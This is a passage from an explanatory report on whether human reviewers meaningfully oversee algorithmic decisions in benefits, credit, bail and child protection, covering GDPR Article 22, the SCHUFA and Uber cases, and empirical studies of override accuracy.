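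The participants were not officials, and nobody's liberty was at stake. Green and Chen reply that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as laypeople, and that behaviour in similar experiments has matched how judges use risk assessments in court. In an earlier experiment they describe, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poorer defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one, though the experiment couldn't show whether their estimates or their priorities had changed.

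In other experiments that Green and Chen review, participants often discounted accurate recommendations, and they were usually wrong when they departed from the algorithm.

The shift in weights gives automation an advantage over advice. Software with a threshold of 60 keeps using 60 until a manager changes it, and the manager can be asked to defend the number. Caseworkers who see a score may start to apply a stricter standard than anyone chose, perhaps without noticing. If officials behave like Green and Chen's participants, an advisory tool can change public policy without anyone deciding to change it.

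### Clinicians' signatures in Medicare

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older Americans, started a programme called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Doctors there who want assurance that Medicare will pay for any of 13 services must ask in advance, and private companies use AI to assess the requests. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but that a human clinician must review every refusal. In an interview for Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*, the founder of one contractor, Humata Health, likewise said that the company's software can approve a request but only a doctor or nurse can refuse one.

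This arrangement should prevent patients from being refused without a person looking at their case. However, clinicians then see only the files that the software did not approve, and they may take the lack of approval as a recommendation to refuse.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and released about 1,000 pages in September 2026. The records show that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Companies earn money from refusals that stand, and a low quality score reduces their payments by only 5–10%. Another contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS about a month before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was finished.

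In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced more than 800 further pages of records in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, Hanson quotes letters from this batch in which CMS challenged four of the six contractors. CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" and told Genzeon that 459 cases still had no decision letter. Zyter, which had sent no decision letters, replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

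CMS says licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the agency also audits the companies' decisions, doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and a company loses its payment if a refusal is overturned on appeal. These statements don't directly address the October records. CMS's description of the programme predates those records, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), which also reports EFF's concern that clinicians may lack the time and authority to override the software.

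These accounts don't show whether the clinicians or the software are deciding. Clinicians could sign every refusal after reviewing it carefully or without reviewing it at all. A large number of refusals is weak evidence, because CMS chose services with a history of waste, and clinicians might have refused the same requests without the software. It would be more useful to know how often clinicians approve a request that the software did not, and how long they spend on each one. The status reports that EFF lists among the records cover technical difficulties, the volume of requests and the timeliness of decisions.

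### If the reviewers change almost nothing

Suppose an office works like the Polish job centres, and its algorithm gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong. Reviewers override 58 decisions, correcting a real mistake each time. That leaves 442 errors, compared with 500 without the reviewers, so removing them would add 58. Those who think autonomy is a distraction would say the agency should worry about the 442 errors that the reviewers miss.

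That conclusion depends on reviewers continuing to behave as they do now. Only an agency that keeps its reviewers can improve their decisions, for example by giving them more time, no longer demanding written reasons, or no longer punishing mistaken overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess show that changing the software can help too. It could recommend refusal less often where overriding a refusal is hard on the caseworker, or show "don't know" in borderline cases so that she can use what she has learned from the file. Some reviewers already resist bad advice under pressure, as the staff at the child-maltreatment hotline did.

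The same figures are also evidence against treating advisory tools as safe. An applicant in this office needs an explanation and an appeal almost as much as one whom the software refuses by itself, because the computed result stands in more than 99% of cases. Polish claimants had no right to appeal their profile, although the tool's designers had meant it to be advisory. If the law protects people only from decisions that no human has signed, an agency can avoid the law's requirements by hiring someone to sign. The European Union's highest court addressed part of this problem in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment by treating a credit score as itself a decision where lenders rely heavily on it.

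## When the law treats a score as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The word "solely" seems to let an agency avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the software's decisions, and regulators and courts have had to decide whether that is enough.

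### What Article 22 covers

The article applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. The refusal that the software sends Anna Pell overnight meets all three conditions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives refusing a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. A spam filter's effects would not be serious enough. An advisory score would normally fall outside the article, because a caseworker still has to decide what to do with it.

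The text is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it as a ban that applies even if no one complains. This matters for someone like Pell, who may never learn that software refused her. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions about them.

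The ban does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the deploying body relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards, which according to the CJEU means the same rights, sound statistical methods, and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination.

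A benefits agency would probably need a law of this kind. Pell's claim also involves information about her health, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Software may use health data to decide her claim on its own only if she explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

Someone has to weigh Pell's claim before the refusal goes out, unless an exception applies. In that case the refusal can take effect first, and a reviewer may look at it only if Pell objects.

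### Why a signature is not enough

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, wrote in its 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". Otherwise the ban would be very easy to avoid. At Pell's agency, a clerk who spent four seconds on each claim could sign a month's worth in about eleven hours, while proper reviews would take 5,000 hours.

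The Dutch data protection authority (AP) proposed a more detailed test in March 2025. PPC Land reports that the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when a case warrants. The counsellors in Poland's job centres had the authority but rarely used it. An inspector applying this test would learn more from their five-minute interviews and the on-screen warning than from the low override rate. Pell's Friday refusal would probably fail the test if the caseworker never opened the file.

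### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. After it gave a lender negative information about a woman the court calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and remove entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

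If the lender made the decision, as SCHUFA argued, OQ could not get a full explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether the score itself could count as the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The court found that all three conditions for such a decision were met. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay, and the calculation was plainly automated. The score's effect was significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

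Treating the score as the decision makes the "solely" requirement much easier to meet. The bank employee acts only after SCHUFA has calculated the score, so her review no longer counts as human involvement in the decision, and the CJEU didn't have to consider how carefully she read the file. In Pell's case, whoever can turn the score into a refusal holds power over her, but the SCHUFA judgment places the legal decision one step earlier, with the company whose score determines the result.

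The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly". If refusals in almost all low-score cases are enough, Poland's profiles would seem to qualify, but the bail recommendations in Utah, which judges often rejected, would not. Most tools will fall between these two, and a court would have to decide whether the reliance on them is strong enough to qualify.

The CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads to refusal, but didn't test whether banks would have refused the same people without the score. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

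The judgment's implications are less clear for an agency that runs its own model. The CJEU stressed that the case involved three parties and that the person scored would otherwise be unable to get an explanation from either company. Pell's agency both calculates the score and decides the claim, so it can't say that someone else has the information. Its caseworker's review would probably still matter, and the dispute would be about whether that review was meaningful.

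In *State v. Loomis*, an American court approached the same issue differently. A Wisconsin judge had cited scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing a man to six years in prison. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) recounts that the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The court said that using the score as the "determinative factor" would raise a constitutional problem, but the sentencing judge had explained that other factors supported the sentence.

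Both courts cared whether the score determined the outcome, but the CJEU relied on a pattern across many loan applications, while the Wisconsin court relied on one judge's account of his own reasoning. A judge may honestly believe that other factors decided a case even though he would have given a different sentence without the score. A well-written explanation is therefore less likely to satisfy the European approach, though that approach needs data on many cases.

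### What the affected person can find out

In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the CJEU considered the explanation given for an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal hard for her to contest.

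The CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, since most people couldn't use either to challenge the result. It may be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the outcome. Pell's agency might say, for example, that without two gaps in her work history she would have scored 55, below the threshold of 60. It would also have to tell her which of her personal data it used, so she could see that the consultant's letter was not included.

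Companies can still claim trade secrets, but they can't use them as a blanket reason to say nothing. They must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. An Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, according to Rijo. That November, a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores.

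### The Uber fine

The largest penalty for automated decisions so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, received the complaint in 2020, but the AP led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, dates the conduct to 2018–2022.

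The AP found that during those years Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for low customer ratings or suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise fares or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. It permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. The AP also found that Uber hadn't told them enough about the automation.

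Uber disputes much of this. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a person reviewed each case before any permanent removal. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company also says it has never automated permanent removals. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and no court had made a final decision as of 8 October. The EDPB states that the violations have stopped.

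The figure of 126 is relevant to the size of the fine, but it covers only one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions. Even a brief suspension can cost a driver a few days' income. The AP also didn't base the fine on the number of drivers. The GDPR caps fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed a little under half of that.

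Uber had some warning that its systems might count as making automated decisions. In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on practices at Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Biber (2024) notes in *Between Humans and Machines* that the court counted calculating fraud scores, as well as deactivating accounts, as automated decisions. The ruling came eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, but after the conduct in the AP's case had ended.

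The AP could find a violation without knowing how many suspensions were wrong, because even a driver who had inflated his fares was entitled to have someone consider his case before he lost his income. The fine therefore doesn't show that the software made many mistakes. To estimate how much harm the automation caused, one would need to know how many suspensions were wrong and how many of those a reviewer would have stopped.

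### Other ways to write the rule

British law had the same Article 22 until 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced it. These define a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, so the regulators' test is now part of the statute. They also reverse the default, so a deploying body may automate significant decisions as long as it provides safeguards, including a way to get human intervention and contest the result. The main restriction is on sensitive data such as health information, so Pell would probably keep stronger protection, but someone the software refused only for having savings above £16,000 might not.

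California's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. Under them, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A caseworker who looked at the score of 71 and never opened the file would not meet these requirements. But the rules bind businesses, so they would help a job applicant or a borrower more than someone claiming a public benefit.

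The EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers advisory tools as well as automated ones, so an agency can't avoid its duties by having a person sign the decision. It classes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The bodies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, but the Act doesn't generally require anyone to weigh each individual case.

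These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May the EU's institutions provisionally agreed to delay them. Two parliamentary committees backed the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). After the full Parliament adopted it, the deal still needed approval from the Council, which represents the member states, and publication in the EU's Official Journal before 2 August. Otherwise the original date would stand, according to *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, an article by iubenda, a company that sells compliance software.

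South Africa's best-known ruling relied on constitutional rights and concerned a monthly grant of 370 rand (about $23) for people with no income. Regulations from 2022 made applications online-only and in many cases treated the computer's result as final. The software searched government databases and applicants' bank accounts for signs of income, and it could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022.

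In January 2025 the High Court struck down several of the regulations, including those that authorised the automated checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 25 August 2026.

Automation explains only part of the fall in numbers. A clerk required to treat every deposit as income would have refused the same people. Automation mattered because no clerk was there to ask what the money was for, and because the appeal was also online-only. The worst fault was a bad definition of income, so the case fits the view that autonomy amplifies other faults.

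### Article 22 may change

The European Commission proposed a looser version of Article 22 in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the contract exception, a company could let software decide alone even if a person could have made the same decision. PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under this text, although companies would still have had to meet the conditions.

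Member states seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, found that an early Council compromise had apparently dropped them. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed this as a step in the right direction. The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October, about seven months after EDRi's assessment, so the earlier draft is only a guide to its contents. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* highlights the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies rather than Article 22.

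The existing Article 22 remains in force for now. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament is expected to agree its own position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. The Commission's version could return during those talks.

### Do these rules protect people or the tools?

Ben Green argues that oversight policies make flawed tools look safe by relying on reviewers who can't correct them, and his objection applies to most of these laws. Requiring *meaningful* involvement doesn't solve this if reviewers with plenty of time and authority still can't tell good advice from bad. The law would then permit the tool because of a safeguard that doesn't work.

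*Supervising Automated Decisions* gives another reason to doubt even careful reviewers. If the software's workings are secret, a reviewer can't know how much weight its prediction deserves. Suppose Pell's caseworker sees the score of 71 and notices two gaps in Pell's work history. If the model has already counted the gaps, the caseworker shouldn't count them again. If it hasn't, they may be a reason to raise her estimate. She can't find out which is true from the screen or by spending more time with the file. The chapter concludes that agencies should use a tool only when they can show that it takes the right considerations into account in the right way.

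A meaningless review could also pass a legal test. The worst reviewers in the benefit example, who did no better than chance, would still override 5,000 of 100,000 refusals, enough to look independent. If they also had full authority and half an hour for each file, a regulator who checked only authority, time and the number of overrides would probably be satisfied.

The best reply to Green is that these laws do more than require human review. CK won a right to an explanation that didn't depend on a reviewer catching a mistake, and the Uber fine gives other companies a financial reason to change their systems. The SCHUFA judgment also answers part of the complaint about legitimacy, because it stops a scoring company from avoiding Article 22 by pointing to a bank employee who nearly always follows the score. A legal test of meaningful involvement gives regulators grounds to demand proof that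 reviewers improve decisions, which is the evidence Green wants.

That reply works better for explanations and penalties than for the review itself. Under Article 22, a deploying body can avoid the ban by showing that its reviewers are genuinely involved, whether or not they improve the decisions. Pell could then have less right to an explanation than someone refused by the software alone, even if the score had settled both cases. Lawmakers could prevent this by giving people an explanation and an appeal whenever an algorithm strongly influences the result, even when a person formally makes the decision.

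## What human override catches and what it costs

A reviewer with full authority and half an hour for each file can still overturn correct decisions. Reviewers must catch two kinds of mistake. A model may receive false information, for example if a database error erases Anna Pell's work history. It may also run as designed and still be wrong about her, because it has no field for the consultant's letter.

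### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether the authorities will place a child outside the home, another predicts whether someone will report the child again, and the screen shows the highest score for any child in the report. A placement score of 18 or more triggers a flag, and staff then need a supervisor's approval to close the report without investigating.

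Some of the scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros in place of the real records. The county later found the fault and disclosed it. De-Arteaga and colleagues could then compare the displayed score with the correct one in 11,802 reports where staff had a free choice.

Staff did well when the displayed score was too low. Among reports showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, against about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low then received services, compared with 15% of the others. The second result is especially useful because it measures good decisions by whether families received services, rather than by the tool's corrected score.

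Staff did less well with flags. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those that should not have been flagged, so they were only about 1.3 times as likely to reject a wrong flag as any flag. If rejecting a correct flag were as bad as accepting a wrong one, reviewers this weak at telling them apart would do more good than harm only if more than two in five flags were wrong. This comparison is a little unfair to the staff, because a correctly calculated flag can still fall on a family that needs no investigation.

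In a later study, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at 10,946 reports from after the launch, allowing for the month, the type of allegation and the worker who took the call. Staff again caught the mistakenly low scores, and they investigated these families more often than correctly scored families with the same true score. One likely reason is that the fault affected some kinds of cases more than others. The researchers could partly predict from the details of a case whether its score would be wrong, so the affected families may have been in more danger than even their corrected scores indicated. Staff may have responded to that danger without suspecting the score.

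The later study also found weak evidence of automation bias. Staff investigated wrongly flagged reports more often than similar reports without a flag, and those investigations led to services less often. But only 41 reports were wrongly flagged, and neither result met the study's standard for statistical significance. The two studies are compatible, because staff may reject wrong flags more easily than right ones and still open some investigations because of them.

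The flag is the closer parallel to Pell's default refusal, which her caseworker can reject only by giving reasons to a supervisor. But the best evidence that staff in Allegheny County corrected the score's errors comes from reports where they could disagree with the score without asking anyone.

Staff also had advantages that other reviewers may lack. They could open the underlying records, which were correct, and many had learned the job before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. The staff corrected some of the fault's effects but do not seem to have noticed the fault. Displaying the tool's inputs might have helped them notice it, but might also have led them to trust the display and stop opening the records.

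### Bail judges and a working tool

The Allegheny studies show that people can compensate for a broken tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether people improve on a working one, using data on 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A tool recommended release or detention, and judges could override it for any reason. The judges detained people in 12% of the cases where the tool recommended release, and released people in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention.

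A lenient judge will see more defendants miss court or commit new crimes, but that may reflect her values rather than her skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same level of leniency. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or are rearrested. The researchers set the tool's threshold so that it would also release 80. If only 16% of those defendants would have missed court or been rearrested, the judge's choice of whom to release has raised the rate by two percentage points. The researchers estimated how detained defendants would have behaved by comparing stricter and more lenient judges who received similar cases.

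On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a judge's review improves accuracy. But the judges in this court reviewed cases only briefly. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers, and the hearing generally took less than five minutes. The law there also lets bail judges consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so it is reasonable to evaluate them on those outcomes. This kind of test could underrate officials who are allowed to weigh other things, such as the effect of a refusal on a family.

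The pattern is similar in other professions. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers who overrode recommendations often ended up with worse hires. They also cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification. Because the hiring result compares managers with one another, it shows that frequent overriding is a bad sign, but not whether a manager who rarely overrides is right when she does.

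### The judge, the tool and both together

The Dane County bail trial also shows how the tool's advice changed the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues published the final version of their analysis in September 2025, still using interim data. The percentages below are calculated from their case counts.

| | Judge without the advice (943 cases) | Judge with the advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
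| Judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, but judge required only a signature | 57% of these recommendations | 48% |
| Tool recommended a signature, but judge set cash bail | 15% of these recommendations | 11% |

The advice changed individual decisions without making them more accurate. The judge disagreed with the tool in 30% of cases when its recommendation was hidden and in 24% when it was visible. The changes went in both directions, so the overall use of cash bail hardly shifted, and the share of mistaken decisions stayed the same.

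The evidence from Dane County seems to support keeping the judge, because the tool alone would have imposed more needless bail, while the evidence from the mid-Atlantic city seems to support removing most of its judges.

Two differences between the studies explain at least part of the conflict. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool with the local formula as it stood, whereas Angelova and colleagues adjusted the threshold to match each judge. Officials in Dane County could make the tool milder without a judge by changing the formula. The Dane County trial also covers only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*. If judges' skill varies as much there as in the mid-Atlantic city, one judge's results are weak evidence of what would happen if the county removed the others.

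Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best way to combine the judge and the tool. Under their best rule, the judge would see the recommendation only for defendants with fairly high risk scores and a warning about violence. This would reduce mistaken decisions about new crimes by about one percentage point. A rule for when the judge should simply follow the tool would guarantee an improvement of only 0.4 points. So automating a carefully chosen part of the work would have gained little in this court.

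### Social workers who used a score well

Grimon and Mills found more favourable evidence about reviewers. They ran a randomised trial in a US county where small teams of social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The teams could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. The researchers then followed 4,681 children through hospital records.

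Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators, who didn't receive the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't.

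The change in the teams' decisions is clearest among children with the top score of 20. Without the tool, those whom teams decided not to investigate went on to suffer more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations on an index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment. With the tool, the figure was about 0.1. Teams still chose not to investigate some of these families, but they got better at choosing which ones. The improvement was only marginally significant, because few children fall into this group.

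In their meeting notes, teams with access to the score wrote more often about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The tool used only past records, while the workers also had the new allegation. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarizing the history, which freed the teams to consider what the latest report added to it.

State law didn't allow the county to decide by score alone, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if it had automatically investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Their assumptions favoured the tool. For example, they assumed that children investigated by workers but not selected by the tool would have been no worse off without the visit. Workers using the score still did slightly better than the tool alone unless investigations had implausibly large benefits, but the difference was within the margin of error.

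For children's health, these estimates can't establish the abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation". The evidence about who gets investigated is firmer. The tool alone would have selected Hispanic and low-income children for investigation significantly more often than workers without the tool did, and the extra investigations would not have reduced harm more than the teams did with the tool's score.

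The results also call for caution because the current analysis leaves out 544 children from an overflow group whose teams didn't consult the tool. Leaving them out is sensible, but it is a change from an earlier version. The score also predicted foster care rather than how much an investigation would help. Some of what the workers added may have been a correction for that choice of target, and a tool designed to predict the benefit of investigating might leave them less to correct.

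### What makes an override useful

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a simple framework for these results. A judge's prediction depends on recorded facts that the tool also has, relevant facts that the tool lacks, and noise such as tiredness or a defendant's manner. An override helps when the judge's extra information outweighs the noise.

The best and worst bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They also used the recorded facts in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

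A reviewer also has to know what the tool leaves out. Grimon and Mills cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled earlier studies and suggests that people and algorithms are more likely to do better together when the people are better at some part of the task and know which part. The agency in the child-protection trial deliberately kept current allegations out of the tool, partly to remind workers that their own judgement mattered. Pell's caseworker would be in a similar position if the screen showed that the score of 71 took no account of medical letters.

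The evidence that more time improves review is weaker. In the child-protection trial, nearly all the improvement came from complex cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. But teams probably talked longer because the cases were difficult, and the longer discussions may not have produced the better decisions. The more skilled bail judges had the same short hearings as the others in their court. Reviewers need enough time to read a letter like Pell's, but more time wouldn't necessarily make weak reviewers good.

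Pressure to agree with the tool has a clearer effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, examined bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they went back to normal. Public scrutiny led the judges to jail more people, but misconduct before trial hardly changed, so there was little sign that anyone was safer.

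That supports removing penalties for reviewers who disagree with the algorithm, but only where the reviewers are good. The judges in the earlier bail study could override it for any reason, and most did so badly.

### Inconsistency and prejudice

Some overrides add arbitrariness that software with a fixed threshold doesn't have. Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. Two defendants with the same record could get different decisions because of who had appeared in court before them, a harm that automation would remove. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address.

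Removing human review wouldn't necessarily remove prejudice, which can enter through the records as well as through the reviewer. De-Arteaga and colleagues estimated what would have happened if Allegheny County had automatically investigated the highest-scoring reports, at the same overall rate. It would have investigated 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others. Staff using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of nine percentage points instead of fifteen. Automatic investigation would have covered 65% of reports from poorer neighbourhoods and 54% from better-off ones, while staff investigated 58% and 57%.

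A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because the groups may face different levels of danger, and these figures don't show whether they do. The racial gap was also nine points before the county had the tool, so staff kept the disparity from growing but didn't reduce it.

It is hard to limit override to skilled reviewers because it is hard to identify them. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge on average and could estimate what share of judges beat the tool, but their results for individual judges were mostly too imprecise. A benefits office with high staff turnover would find this even harder. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to concentrate on the most relevant facts that the tool does not consider, such as whether a defendant can afford bail.

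Showing people an AI's possible bias may also help them decide more fairly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to make simulated parole decisions. Some recommendations came with a chart showing how ethnically biased the AI might be. Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided unaided, but the chart was only marginally better than balanced recommendations without it. The researchers had balanced the recommendations and generated the bias figures at random, so participants weren't responding to a real system's faults.

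### Whether better models change the balance

Most of these results come from simple tools. The score in Grimon and Mills's trial came from a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and the Dane County assessment adds up a few facts about age and criminal history. More capable models might leave reviewers with less to correct.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to test this by giving Llama 3, an openly available language model, the same facts about each defendant that the Dane County tool used and asking it to choose between cash bail and release on a signature. Like the tool, it was harsher than the judge and would have imposed more needless bail. But much stronger models have since replaced Llama 3, and the researchers gave it only a short list of recorded facts. They didn't test its ability to read documents that a scoring formula can't use, which is what language models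 do best.

Daish and colleagues didn't use a working model, and the child-protection trial tested an older kind of tool. So although the studies from 2025 and 2026 improve our understanding of when reviewers help, they don't show that current models have strengthened or weakened the case for human review.

A current language model could read the consultant's letter in Pell's file and the new allegation that gave the social workers their advantage. If the software takes account of both, a reviewer who reads the same file may add little except noise.

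Reviewers could still add information that isn't in the file. Pell's caseworker could phone her and learn that the gaps in her work history were hospital stays. Staff could also catch faults like the one in Allegheny County if they had their own access to the original records. Improving the model wouldn't prevent errors when the database sends it zeros, unless the model has other evidence of what the records should say.

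Grimon and Mills argue that giving a tool more data isn't always better when people make the final decision, because reviewers work best when they have information the tool lacks. But if a benefits agency keeps medical letters out of its software to give caseworkers a useful role, claimants depend on the caseworkers to read the letters. If it includes the letters, the software may make fewer mistakes, and caseworkers will have fewer good reasons to overrule it.

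## Public programmes that removed human judgement

Several governments have removed human judgement from entire benefit and care programmes. These cases are far from matched comparisons, because the agencies usually changed the rule or the number of cases when they changed the reviewer's role. But the changes affected many people, and it is often possible to work out which one caused the harm.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

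In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using software called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. Staff had previously investigated suspicious claims and decided whether the claimant had lied. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and, when the two didn't match, sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no reply came within ten days, the software could record fraud and issue a repayment notice without anyone looking at the claim. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking. The penalty was four times the overpayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

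A mismatch often had an innocent explanation. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software could spread the total evenly over every week. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The software would assign her about $460 for each of the 13 weeks, so she would seem to have hidden earnings in weeks when she earned nothing.

The agency stopped letting software make these findings alone in 2015, and later reviewed the findings from the previous two years.

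| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

"Wrong" here means that the agency found no fraud, although some of these people may still have received too much by honest mistake.

The gap between the 85% and 44% error rates probably overstates the effect of having staff involved. About 34,200 of the software's findings were wrong and 6,000 were right. To bring the error rate down to 44%, staff would have had to stop 86% of the wrong findings without stopping any correct ones. No reviewers in the bail or child-protection studies came close to that. The two groups of claims probably differed from the start. For example, cases may have been more likely to reach a member of staff if the claimant had answered the questionnaire.

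Removing the staff still did a lot of harm, because almost any review would have improved a process this inaccurate. Even if staff had cancelled one finding in ten at random, they would have removed about 3,400 wrong findings and about 600 correct ones.

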